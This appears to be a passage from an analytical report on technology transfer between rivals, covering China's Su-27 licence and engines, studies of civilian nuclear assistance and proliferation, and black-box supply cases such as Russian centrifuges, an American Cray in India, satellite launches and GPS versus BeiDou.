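### The engine Russia kept

The Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, is a turbofan, like the British Spey that China licensed in 1975. Russia refused to let China make the AL-31FN, the version used in another Chinese fighter, the J-10. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009), Chinese engineers then stole as much of the technology as they could and designed the WS-10A. Officials had approved the engine for production by 2009, but it apparently still had problems with quality and performance.

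At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11 family reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flying, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. A fighter that flies 150 hours a year would need five overhauls a year instead of one every two or three years. An air force with such engines would struggle to train its pilots properly, and would find it even harder to fight a long war.

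China therefore kept using Russian engines long after the licence ended. The early J-20 prototypes had them, and in 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a much improved Russian derivative of the Su-27. The J-20 entered service with Chinese engines, but in November 2018, 26 years after the first Su-27s arrived, three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show had gone back to Russian ones.

### How much time the licence saved

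Gilli and Gilli treat the J-11B's troubles as evidence that even a well-supported copier struggles. The licence looks more useful when the airframe, electronics and engine are considered separately. The savings in the table are rough estimates of how much sooner China learned to make each part.

| Part | What Russia supplied | When China had its own | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Documents, kits and training | About 2003 | Four to eight years, probably nearer four |
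| Radar and avionics | Finished equipment | About 2007 | Two years at most |
| Engine | Finished engines | About 2009, with serious faults | Little or none |

China took about eight years from the 1995 agreement to make its own airframe parts to a good standard. A rough guide to T(alone) is the J-20, which took about twelve years from launch to testing and twenty to enter service. A stealth fighter is harder to design than a Su-27, so twelve to sixteen years seems reasonable for an unlicensed aircraft of the Su-27's class. That suggests the licence saved roughly four to eight years, probably closer to four, because China already owned finished Su-27s that its engineers could measure. China later copied the Su-33, a carrier-based relative, without a Russian licence by working from an aircraft it had bought in Ukraine, but by then Shenyang's engineers had years of practice on the J-11.

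The licence helped much less with electronics. Russia supplied these as finished sets, and Israel had already given China know-how in radar, avionics and fire control during the 1980s. Installing the Russian equipment may have taught Shenyang how the systems fit together, which might have saved a year or two.

Imported AL-31F engines let Chinese pilots fly modern fighters in the 1990s, more than a decade before China had a dependable engine of its own. But buying complete aircraft would have given China the same benefit. Chinese engineers could examine the imported engines, which perhaps helped with the WS-10, but they were not trained to make them. The imports also made developing a Chinese engine less urgent, as the stored British Speys had done for the JH-7.

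This pattern fits Gilli and Gilli's theory better than their pessimism about imitation would suggest. China made rapid progress on the part that Russian teachers helped it with, but struggled for decades with the part for which it had only examples.

### Has China caught up since 2019?

Gilli and Gilli quoted specialists who placed Chinese engine makers one to two generations behind the leaders, with poor prospects of narrowing the gap soon. That forecast was too pessimistic. According to the US Defense Department, the J-10 and J-20 had switched to Chinese WS-10 engines by the end of 2021, less than three years after the article appeared. The more powerful WS-15, which the J-20's designers had wanted from the start, has taken longer, and there is little public evidence of how reliable it is in squadron service. Gilli and Gilli were right that China would find no short cut. The switch to the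 WS-10 came 29 years after the first Su-27 deliveries, about as long as China took to make the Spey independently.

In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters with Chinese long-range missiles shot down Indian aircraft, reportedly including at least one French-built Rafale. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, opens with a Pakistani commander's boast about the kills and argues that China has caught up with the West or even passed it. The battle depended mainly on missiles, sensors and tactics, so it is weak evidence about stealth or engines, but it does support Farley's view that China has found precision weapons easier to master than stealth.

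However, a US Air Force analysis from June 2026, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), found that China regards advanced technology as the basis of American success with stealth. The analysis attributes that success to the way the Americans combine stealth with every other part of an air campaign. An American officer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a buyer does not learn how to run an air war from a licence for an aircraft.

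China can be a dangerous rival without matching the F-22. Lind (2024) found that great powers have often competed vigorously with the leading state while having only a quarter or a third of its GDP, and the Soviet Union, whose GDP peaked at about 44 per cent of America's, did so for decades. A large fleet of slightly inferior J-20s could do great damage, so a licence can matter even when the copy never equals the original.

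MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, while noting that China has greatly increased its own research. Russian instructors taught Shenyang to build a modern fighter airframe, and Lewis adds that Western aircraft companies taught Chinese workers accurate machining and welding in joint factories. The engines owe much more to China's own spending and persistence, though it relied on Russian imports during the long time it took to develop them. China's newest fighter designs have no obvious foreign original. In December 2024 onlookers photographed two types of tailless fighter flying over Chinese cities, before the United States had shown the public one of its own.

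## Does civilian nuclear assistance bring a rival closer to the bomb?

Unlike a licence to build fighters, which is openly a military deal, nuclear assistance usually serves electricity, medicine or research. But power stations and bombs need many of the same materials, plants and skills. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under the name "Atoms for Peace", and governments have since signed more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements. Many countries received help and very few built a bomb, so political scientists could compare recipients with other countries over half a century. They found that help with the plants that make bomb material is clearly dangerous, but they still disagree about ordinary civilian help.

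### One design, four measures of help

The main studies all use the country-year as their unit, so India in 1964 is one observation and India in 1965 is another. For each country-year, the researcher records what nuclear help the country had received, how rich and industrialised it was, and whether it had dangerous enemies or a nuclear-armed ally. The researcher then checks whether the country went on to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb. One common version is the Cox hazard model:

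h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁ × help + β₂ × industry + β₃ × rivalry + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which countries that do not yet have the bomb acquire it in year t, and h₀(t) is that rate when all the listed factors are zero. Receiving help multiplies the rate by exp(β₁), so a β₁ of zero means help makes no difference.

The studies differ mainly in what they count as help. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) counts civilian cooperation agreements between two governments, which cover everything from training scientists to supplying reactors. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with building weapons, supplies of bomb-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material as well as reactor fuel.

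In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the aid projects of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects nuclear technology. They focused on "fuel-cycle" projects, such as uranium exploration and reactor operation. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) looked at whether a country had a power reactor, regardless of who had supplied it.

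| Study | Years | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 1950–2000 | Civilian cooperation agreements | More weapons programmes and more bombs, especially in threatened countries |
| Kroenig | 1945–2000 | Sensitive assistance | About eight times the risk of acquiring the bomb |
| Brown and Kaplow | 1972–2000 | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Chance of having a weapons programme rises from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent |
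| Miller | 1954–2000 | Power reactors running or under construction | No significant effect after adjusting for wealth and industry |

None of these results measures time saved. Many governments that received no help gave up on the bomb, so the higher success rate among recipients may reflect persistence as well as speed.

### Does ordinary civilian help matter?

Fuhrmann argued that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes a bomb more likely. In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he reasoned that civilian help creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which may later lobby for a weapons programme, and a body of experts who make such a programme look feasible. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

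Four critics, including Kroenig, responded in the journal that had published Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann answered them in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In a 2009 article, Kroenig had already tested whether foreign help with building a research or power reactor made a country more likely to acquire the bomb. Contrary to Fuhrmann's argument, the estimated effect was negative in every version of the test and statistically significant in some. Kroenig suggested that countries might be keeping the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear energy.

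Miller later objected that an agreement often leads to nothing. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. The agreements are therefore a poor measure of energy programmes. The objection weakens Fuhrmann's own argument less, because a country can train physicists under an agreement without building a power reactor.

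Brown and Kaplow found that once they included IAEA projects, neither civilian agreements nor sensitive assistance significantly affected whether a country had a weapons programme. This casts some doubt on both Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's findings. However, Brown and Kaplow's data start in 1972, when China and Israel already had the bomb, so they could not include two of the three successes on which Kroenig's result depends. They also studied whether a country was running a weapons programme, while Kroenig studied whether it acquired a weapon.

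They found that a country with about four fuel-cycle projects was five times as likely to have a weapons programme as one with the average of 0.7. For most countries the chance remained below 1 per cent, but for a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects added 12 percentage points.

The sums were small. In 2010 the IAEA spent about $6.6 million on fuel-cycle projects worldwide, hardly enough to pay for a bomb. The projects may have contributed more through knowledge than through money. A former IAEA inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources the agency had helped to develop. This is one unnamed official's account, but it shows how a modest uranium survey could remove a serious obstacle to building a bomb.

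### Three countries and a very large effect

Kroenig argues that sensitive help works because a supplier can provide a proven design and people who know how to make it work. This is similar to the explanation for lasers and steel. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Iraq, by contrast, tried several methods of enrichment between 1981 and 1991, mostly without success.

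Kroenig's main estimate is that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. His standard error is compatible with anything from about twice to 28 times the risk. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. The result remains statistically significant without any one of these three, but not without any two.

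Kroenig lists 12 recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, and only four had nuclear weapons by the time he wrote. He also says Egypt failed because suppliers kept turning it down, although he lists it as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980. Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect than foreign help, raising the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about thirtyfold. That fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since a country without steelworks and a large electricity supply would struggle to use the help it received.

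### Why power reactors may hold a country back

In Miller's simplest comparison, 0.17 per cent of countries with a running power reactor started a weapons programme in an average year, against 0.25 per cent of countries without one. If the first group also includes countries with a reactor under construction, the result reverses, to 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent.

These percentages come from about 15 programme starts. Only one, Argentina's, was in a country with a running reactor, and only about four were in countries with one running or under construction. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, countries in this broader group had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The data therefore do not support the idea that power stations commonly lead to bombs, though they cannot rule out a moderate effect.

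Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries that sought the bomb got it. From 1954 onwards, four of the nine seekers with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. The gap widens if North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, but Miller had good reason not to count it. North Korea's reactors were not connected to power lines, and an international consortium had abandoned work on a nuclear power station there before the country's first bomb test in 2006.

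Miller thinks power reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder, partly because they attract attention. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in 15 per cent of its assessments of countries with nuclear energy programmes, against 52 per cent for other countries. It overestimated the countries with energy programmes far more often, so its assessments of them were not much more accurate overall. But a government that fears a bomb is more likely to act, even if its fear is exaggerated. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme and in 9 per cent if they did not.

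A country that depends on imported fuel also has more to lose by seeking a bomb. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to make bomb material as a by-product of its energy programme. By 1963, however, Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water made more financial sense than those using natural uranium and heavy water. Sweden would have to buy the enriched fuel from the United States and accept American safeguards and inspections, which created an obstacle to a weapons programme.

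Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of a developing country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. If so, a recipient could take longer to build a bomb with foreign help than alone. Sweden and Taiwan support this argument only partly. Foreign suppliers gave them a reason to stop, but there is no sign that their engineers became less capable.

### Countries that want a bomb look for help

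All these comparisons face a selection problem, because countries that want a bomb have more reason to seek nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian help. If such states then build more bombs than others, the cause may be their determination rather than the help. In Miller's list, ten countries had an energy programme while they were seeking weapons, and five of them, including France and South Korea, began building power reactors only after they had started on the bomb.

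Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching each observation of a country that had received sensitive help with a similar one that had not. The estimated effect grew to nearly 13 times the risk. But he matched countries on factors such as wealth, rivalries, alliances and trade, and had no measure of how badly a government wanted the bomb. A more useful test covers only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme. Those that received sensitive help were about 4.4 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference must still reflect determination, because the governments that tried hardest to find a supplier were probably also the least willing to give up.

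Brown and Kaplow found that countries with more fuel-cycle projects were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, which suggests that some of the help came before the decision to start one. The evidence is weak, because the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level and a government may consider a bomb for years before it formally decides to build one.

Selection effects can also make reactor aid look safer than it is. Suppliers of power reactors usually demand inspections and a promise of peaceful use, and the governments that accept those terms are often the ones with little interest in weapons. Kroenig could therefore have found no link between reactor aid and the spread of nuclear weapons even if reactors made bombs easier to build.

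### Soviet help for China's bomb

The history of a single programme can at least show whether the decision to build a bomb came before the foreign help. China's leaders made that decision in January 1955. The Soviet Union began with civilian aid, including a research reactor that started up near Beijing in 1958. In October 1957 it secretly promised China a sample bomb and the technology to make its own.

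According to Kroenig, between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for reprocessing plants at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. It did so partly because it feared an American attack on China after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. But relations between the two governments were already worsening. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its nuclear experts along with those at the steel plants of the 156 Projects. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

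The 1964 test came seven years after the Soviet promise and nearly ten after China's own decision. Comparing China's two routes to bomb material helps to estimate T(alone). By 1960 the Soviet Union had delivered most of the equipment for the uranium plant at Lanzhou, and the bomb tested in 1964 used uranium. Work on the plutonium reactor had barely begun when the Soviet experts left. Chinese engineers had to finish it largely by themselves, and China did not test a device containing plutonium until December 1968.

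That four-year gap is a rough estimate of how much time the Soviet equipment saved. It may overstate the saving, because China chose to prioritise uranium after 1960 and delay the reactor, or understate it, because the plutonium engineers also had Soviet training and designs. A saving of three to five years seems reasonable. Soviet leaders had stopped helping more than four years before the test, but by then China had the equipment and enough trained people to finish the work.

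### The CIRUS reactor and India's test

Canada offered India a research reactor, CIRUS, in 1955, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960, and in 1964 India finished a plant that could extract plutonium from its used fuel.

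Weeks after the Chinese test in October 1964, Indian Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri approved preliminary work on a nuclear explosive. Soviet help to China had thus probably encouraged India's programme. The project lapsed after Shastri died in January 1966 and resumed in 1972. On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion", using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Canada then suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in 1976.

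India's next large research reactor, Dhruva, gives some idea of how long India would have needed to build CIRUS without Canada. Indian engineers designed and built Dhruva themselves in about ten years, starting it up in 1985. CIRUS took five years from Canada's offer to start-up, so the offer appears to have saved about five years. Dhruva was bigger and so slower to build, but its engineers had already worked on CIRUS for years. An Indian team starting from nothing in 1955 would probably have taken longer than ten years, so a fair estimate of the time saved is five to eight years.

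CIRUS gave India the option of a bomb much sooner, but Indian politics determined when it tested one. India had a reactor and a working plutonium plant by the second half of the 1960s, but its government waited. A home-built reactor that started up in, say, 1967 could still have produced plutonium in time for a test in the mid-1970s, so without CIRUS the test would not necessarily have come five to eight years later.

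The statistical studies also treat CIRUS inconsistently. Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive assistance, so India is missing from his list of recipients. Miller leaves out research reactors and counts India only because of its power stations. The best-known case of civilian aid that ended in a nuclear explosion therefore supports Fuhrmann's finding, because his measure includes such agreements, but hardly affects the other two results. A research reactor without inspections is much more dangerous to supply than a power station whose fuel the supplier controls, and an average across all reactors hides that difference.

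### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

A nuclear state sometimes wants its rival to have better technology. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code. American officials reasoned that an unauthorised Soviet launch would be as disastrous for the United States as for the Soviet Union, so they let Moscow know about the idea.

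*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when sharing nuclear safety technology succeeds. It compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China and Russia in the 1990s, and Pakistan after its 1998 tests. Ding argues that much depends on how complicated the technology is. A state can pass on a simple safety measure by describing it. Complex systems require know-how, so weapons scientists from both countries have to work together, and each side risks revealing how its own weapons work.

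American and Russian laboratories built enough trust in the 1990s to cooperate closely on warhead safety. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories broke down at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying. Pakistan received American training and equipment for guarding its weapons, but not the most advanced locks. Politics, rather than complexity, could explain much of this pattern, since Russia was then a partner in need of money and China was suspected of spying. Four cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

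Safety technology also has some military value. A government that worries about theft or a rogue officer may store its warheads apart from its missiles. With reliable locks, it might keep complete weapons ready for use and spread them among more units.

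## What happens when a state sells the use of a technology but keeps the technology?

In the 1990s Russia sold China working uranium enrichment plants while trying to keep the centrifuge design secret. This was black-box supply, in which the supplier provides working equipment on terms that stop the buyer from opening or copying it. Other suppliers have offered the use of supercomputers, satellites and navigation signals on similar terms, and AI companies now do so when they sell access to a model through an interface. The user benefits immediately but is not supposed to learn how to build the technology. Yet China had a new centrifuge of its own nine years after signing the Russian contract and later built its own navigation system, and India built its own supercomputers. Both countries learned very little of how to do this from using the supplied technology. They learned more from contact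 with the supplier's engineers and equipment, and a good deal from research they had already begun.

### Russian centrifuges in Chinese buildings

Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and, at much higher concentrations, bombs. China had enriched uranium since 1964 by gaseous diffusion, an older process that uses far more electricity than spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Russia's electricity use for enrichment fell about tenfold when it switched to centrifuges, according to Bukharin's *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004). China had probably stopped making uranium for bombs by 1987, and it wanted centrifuges to make fuel for its new power stations.

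Chinese researchers began studying centrifuges in 1958 and built one in 1981 from material published abroad, according to Arms Control Wonk's *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013). They opened a pilot plant at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, in the mid-1980s. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015) reports that the effort did not go well. A. Q. Khan, who had taken European centrifuge designs to Pakistan, claimed to have set up a plant near Hanzhong too. If he did, it can't have helped much, because China decided in the early 1990s to buy Russian machines instead.

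Russia and China signed an agreement in December 1992 and a contract three months later. Russia supplied the centrifuges and technical help, and from November 1994 it ran a small installation to train Chinese workers. The first part of the Hanzhong plant opened in early 1997, a year ahead of schedule. The first two phases, both at Hanzhong, cost about $150 million. Two more phases brought Russian-supplied capacity to 1.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year, and the last of them began normal operation in 2013. A SWU measures the work needed to enrich uranium, and a large reactor needs about 130,000 SWU a year.

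Russia protected its design mainly by selling old machines. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, said the technology was 15 years old and that Russia's own plants would soon have centrifuges with 1.5 to 2 times the capacity. The Russians also covered some sensitive equipment, though not the centrifuges, and signed an agreement with China on confidential information. A broader 1996 nuclear agreement set terms for reproducing or re-exporting anything either side supplied, according to Aladko (2023), in *Russia-China Cooperation in Nuclear Energy*. Mikhailov's successor, Yevgeny Adamov, offered to build as many plants as the Chinese wanted. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that the work was turnkey and involved no transfer of technology.

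Some of the Russians were less sure. Bukharin quotes one participant as saying, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good". The Defense Science Board, after all, had ranked turnkey factories first among ways to pass on a technology. Russia taught the Chinese to run a plant, and Chinese staff looked after the machines every day in a Chinese building.

China's state nuclear company, CNNC, began what it called localising the imported technology soon after it arrived. It produced its first centrifuge of the new type in 2002 and opened a full-sized demonstration plant at Lanzhou in July 2010. CNNC credited its success to long and painstaking research, according to World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge*. It also claims full intellectual property rights over a later generation, described in IPFM's *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant*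 (2018). Zhang thinks the Chinese design is probably based on the Russian one. This is plausible because the failed pilot plant had apparently used a different type of centrifuge from Russia's. If Zhang is right, Chinese engineers gave up their own approach after seeing the Russian one work.

They may also have had help that Russia never agreed to. In 2000 Russian security officers in the Urals arrested a Chinese national who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers. The arrest suggests that somebody wanted information that the plants at Hanzhong had not provided, but it doesn't show that the buyer worked for CNNC or that others obtained more without being caught.

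Buying Russian centrifuges gave China about 13 years of cheap enrichment, from 1997 to 2010, before it had a comparable plant of its own. It is harder to estimate how much sooner China learned to build centrifuges. Serious work had begun in 1977, and 15 years later China still had no plant it wanted to keep, so the Russian machines probably saved several years at least. But its researchers had already spent decades on the problem, which made them much better able to learn from a working example.

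The conditions on peaceful use covered the Russian plants, and international inspectors visit the two oldest, but the conditions could not cover what Chinese engineers had learned. A smaller plant near Emeishan, which Zhang now dates to 2007, seems to have been a pilot for the Chinese design. He thinks it most likely serves military purposes, or both military and civilian ones.

Outside analysts disagree about how good the Chinese machines are. Zhang estimates that the Chinese plants produce about 40 per cent more per square metre of floor than the first Russian ones, while Arms Control Wonk estimated about a third less. Both relied on satellite photographs. At Lanzhou, Arms Control Wonk treated two large halls as one plant of 500,000 SWU, while Zhang treats each hall as a separate plant of that size. Zhang had two more years of evidence and had talked to Chinese nuclear experts, who have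 reasons to speak well of their own machines. Whatever their quality, China can now build these machines in very large numbers. Zhang's estimates from September 2026 add up to about 11 million SWU a year at the three main sites, of which the Russian plants provide about a seventh.

Russia never cut China off. China developed its own centrifuges because it wanted to be self-sufficient, and CNNC's chief engineer for enrichment said in 2013 that the technology had to be completely independent. But China kept buying from Russia. In 2007, five years after the first Chinese centrifuge, the two countries agreed on the last Russian-supplied phase and on 11 years of enriched uranium deliveries, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and China deal on uranium, enrichment and power*. Russia supplied newer machines this time, perhaps because it had less to lose by then. China also returned to Russia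 for the power station at Tianwan, where it built the third pair of reactors itself and then bought the fourth pair from Russia, as Aladko describes.

### A Cray under American guard

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India* reported that American officials feared the sale could have grave consequences in a region where India had exploded a nuclear device and Pakistan was said to be close to doing so. But refusing would have damaged relations that Washington was trying to improve.

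India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 it settled for the weaker XMP-14. *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, in the Los Angeles Times, called this the first American sale of such an advanced computer to a non-Western country with close Soviet ties. The following month K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, defended the deal in an answer published by the upper house of India's parliament, saying that the two models contained exactly the same technology, with identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). Washington was therefore limiting how much computing power India got, since anyone studying a Cray processor could have learned as much from either model.

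The supervision also covered how the machine was used. The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre in Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Indian aeronautical engineers who wanted to use it could not. *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts that the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness" and that Cray officials cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked. Guards in the room were a stronger safeguard than the computer printouts from the Kama truck plant.

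The limit on computing power seems to have eased over time. Business Standard later described the centre's machine as an XMP-216. The first digit in Cray's naming system gives the number of processors, so India apparently got its second processor eventually.

India also built its own computers. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which produced the first PARAM supercomputer within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the effort at 300 person-years and 370 million rupees, when one advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. Washington had agreed to sell India a Cray before C-DAC existed, though Indians often say that America refused them one and they built their own. The article mentions the supercomputer "denied to India" and, a few lines later, the one the United States had grudgingly sold. The refusal of the better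 model, and the guards, may well have helped C-DAC's founders get funding, but India would probably have wanted a computer industry anyway.

Nothing suggests that PARAM's designers learned from the Cray. A Cray of that period relied on a few extremely fast processors, while PARAM linked many ordinary ones, which India could buy abroad. PARAM's engineers therefore had to work out how to divide a calculation among processors and keep them all busy. Years of running weather forecasts on the Cray would have taught them little about that. The only staff move Down To Earth mentions went the other way, when C-DAC lost a few key engineers to Silicon Graphics, Cray's new owner.

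By the mid-1990s C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. Their theoretical speed was high, but they were awkward to use because each customer had to adapt its own programs. One of the engineers who had left likened a Cray to a product and a PARAM to a prototype. The complaint was fair, although he was working for Cray's side by then.

The Cray still gave India roughly five to ten years of forecasts that it could not have produced on its own computers, judging by when Indian laboratories offered alternatives. In 1994 the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore offered a standby machine, Flosolver, which it said had the same computing power as the Cray at a fortieth of the price, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). Some years later C-DAC proposed a system that could run the centre's weather code about twice as fast as the Cray, which was then nearly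 ten years old.

India later went back to Cray. In January 2018 its two fastest computers were both Crays, and one of them was in the same weather forecasting centre (Feldman, *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*, 2018).

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

From 1990, Chinese Long March rockets launched American-built communications satellites, several for companies with Chinese shareholders. Those companies got television and telephone links without learning how to make a satellite. However, China's rocket makers had to handle the satellites, so a 1988 agreement between the two governments let American staff guard them from their arrival in China until launch. Chinese engineers were to receive only the information they needed to fit the satellite to the rocket, such as its weight, dimensions and the vibration it could withstand.

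The trouble came when rockets failed. Hughes, an American satellite maker, lost satellites in launches in December 1992 and January 1995. Its engineers investigated and discussed with the Chinese the weaknesses they found in the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. In February 1996 a new type of Long March crashed into a hillside seconds after take-off, carrying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. The official death toll was six. Insurers required an outside review before covering the next launch, and a Loral engineer chaired it. The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation and pointed to a different part of the guidance system. Loral then sent their report to China without an export licence from the State Department.

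A US House committee under Christopher Cox investigated both companies. The Cox Report, the public version of its findings released in May 1999, concluded that the companies had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and that China could apply the lessons to missiles. It also described a more direct leak. The guards had been there to protect an intact satellite. After the 1996 crash, Chinese officials kept the Americans away from the site for several hours, and nobody ever recovered the satellite's encryption boards.

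Later that year a group of scholars at Stanford, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the China specialist Alastair Iain Johnston, published a detailed criticism of the Cox Report, in which they found factual errors and conclusions that its evidence did not support. The critics' argument about missiles is stronger than the committee's. A missile warhead does not travel under a fairing built for a large satellite, and China had been building long-range missiles for decades without American advice. But the Cox committee was right that outside experts had helped diagnose faults, and a good method for finding faults is useful on any rocket.

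China's rockets became much more reliable. After another failure in August 1996, no Long March launch failed until 2009. Chinese engineers had their own flight data, had changed their quality control and badly wanted foreign customers back, so they would surely have found the guidance fault eventually without the reviewers. The reviewers probably saved them some months, and perhaps another rocket.

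Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Those penalties concerned exports without the proper licences, and the sums do not measure how much China learned. Congress had meanwhile moved satellite licensing back to the State Department, and launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets soon stopped. China was already building its own communications satellites, and there is little public evidence that it learned how from the guarded American ones.

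### GPS and the missiles of 1996

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, comes closest to giving others the use of a technology without the technology itself. Its satellites broadcast time signals, and a receiver works out its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. The US government publishes the format of the civilian signal, so anyone can build a receiver. The United States still controls the satellites and the encrypted military signal. Until May 2000 it also deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres.

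China used GPS widely and then built BeiDou, which now covers the whole world. The usual explanation is the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. In 2009 a retired Chinese colonel told the *South China Morning Post* that the army had lost track of two of them, apparently because the United States had interfered with GPS. He called it an unforgettable humiliation that had persuaded China to build its own system. Chinese writers also say that the United States cut off the GPS signal at sea to the *Yinhe*, a cargo ship it wrongly accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran.

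The dates rule out the 1996 story as the origin of BeiDou.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The engineer Chen Fangyun proposes a Chinese system with two satellites |
| 1989 | Chinese engineers test the idea with two communications satellites |
| 1993 | The *Yinhe* incident |
| 1994 | The government approves BeiDou |
| March 1996 | China fires missiles near Taiwan |
| 2000 | The first two BeiDou satellites reach orbit |
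| 2012 | BeiDou serves Asia and the Pacific |
| 2020 | BeiDou serves the whole world |

The colonel's account has other weaknesses. The United States has never confirmed it, and Chinese ballistic missiles of the time steered mainly by inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal. GPS satellites broadcast to everybody below them, so switching them off over the Taiwan Strait would have affected ships and airliners from many countries. Local jamming is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it. The timing of the *Yinhe* story at least fits, since the incident came a year before the government approved BeiDou, but that story also rests on later Chinese accounts.

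The crisis could still have helped the case for a larger system. China had approved a modest regional one in 1994, and a humiliation in 1996, real or imagined, would have been a good argument for the much more expensive global version. In 2003 China also promised €200 million to Galileo, the European system, but it got less influence there than it wanted and put its effort into BeiDou. The best-supported reason for building BeiDou is that the GPS signal belonged to the armed forces of a likely enemy.

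China learned from using GPS that satellite navigation was worth having, and it gained an industry of receiver makers, but it did not learn how to build the satellites. Unlike GPS, the first BeiDou system required users to send a signal through the satellites to a ground station, which calculated their position and sent it back. Later versions adopted the GPS approach, whose principles were in textbooks. China reportedly first went to a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo to get the atomic clocks, one of the hardest parts.

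### Learning, and the power to cut access

The user's engineers seem to have learned more when they worked more closely with the supplier's people and machines. Satellite navigation and weather forecasting involved almost no such contact, and the first systems that China and India built worked on different principles from the ones they had been using. Chinese rocket engineers learned something from Americans when the two sides investigated a crash together. Chinese enrichment workers had Russian instructors and worked with Russian machines for years, and of the four products, only theirs seems to resemble the supplier's. Repairs and accident investigations may therefore be riskier for a supplier than ordinary use, because its engineers then have to explain how things work.

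The power to cut access had a less predictable effect. No supplier is known to have used it against China's enrichment plants or India's weather computer, and claims that it was used with GPS are unproven. China and India built alternatives anyway, but they didn't hurry because they could use the foreign technology in the meantime. BeiDou took 26 years from approval to global coverage, and Chinese drivers, ships and surveyors could use GPS for free throughout. A supplier can thus keep most of a rival's civilian users for decades but lose its army, which has to plan for a cutoff.

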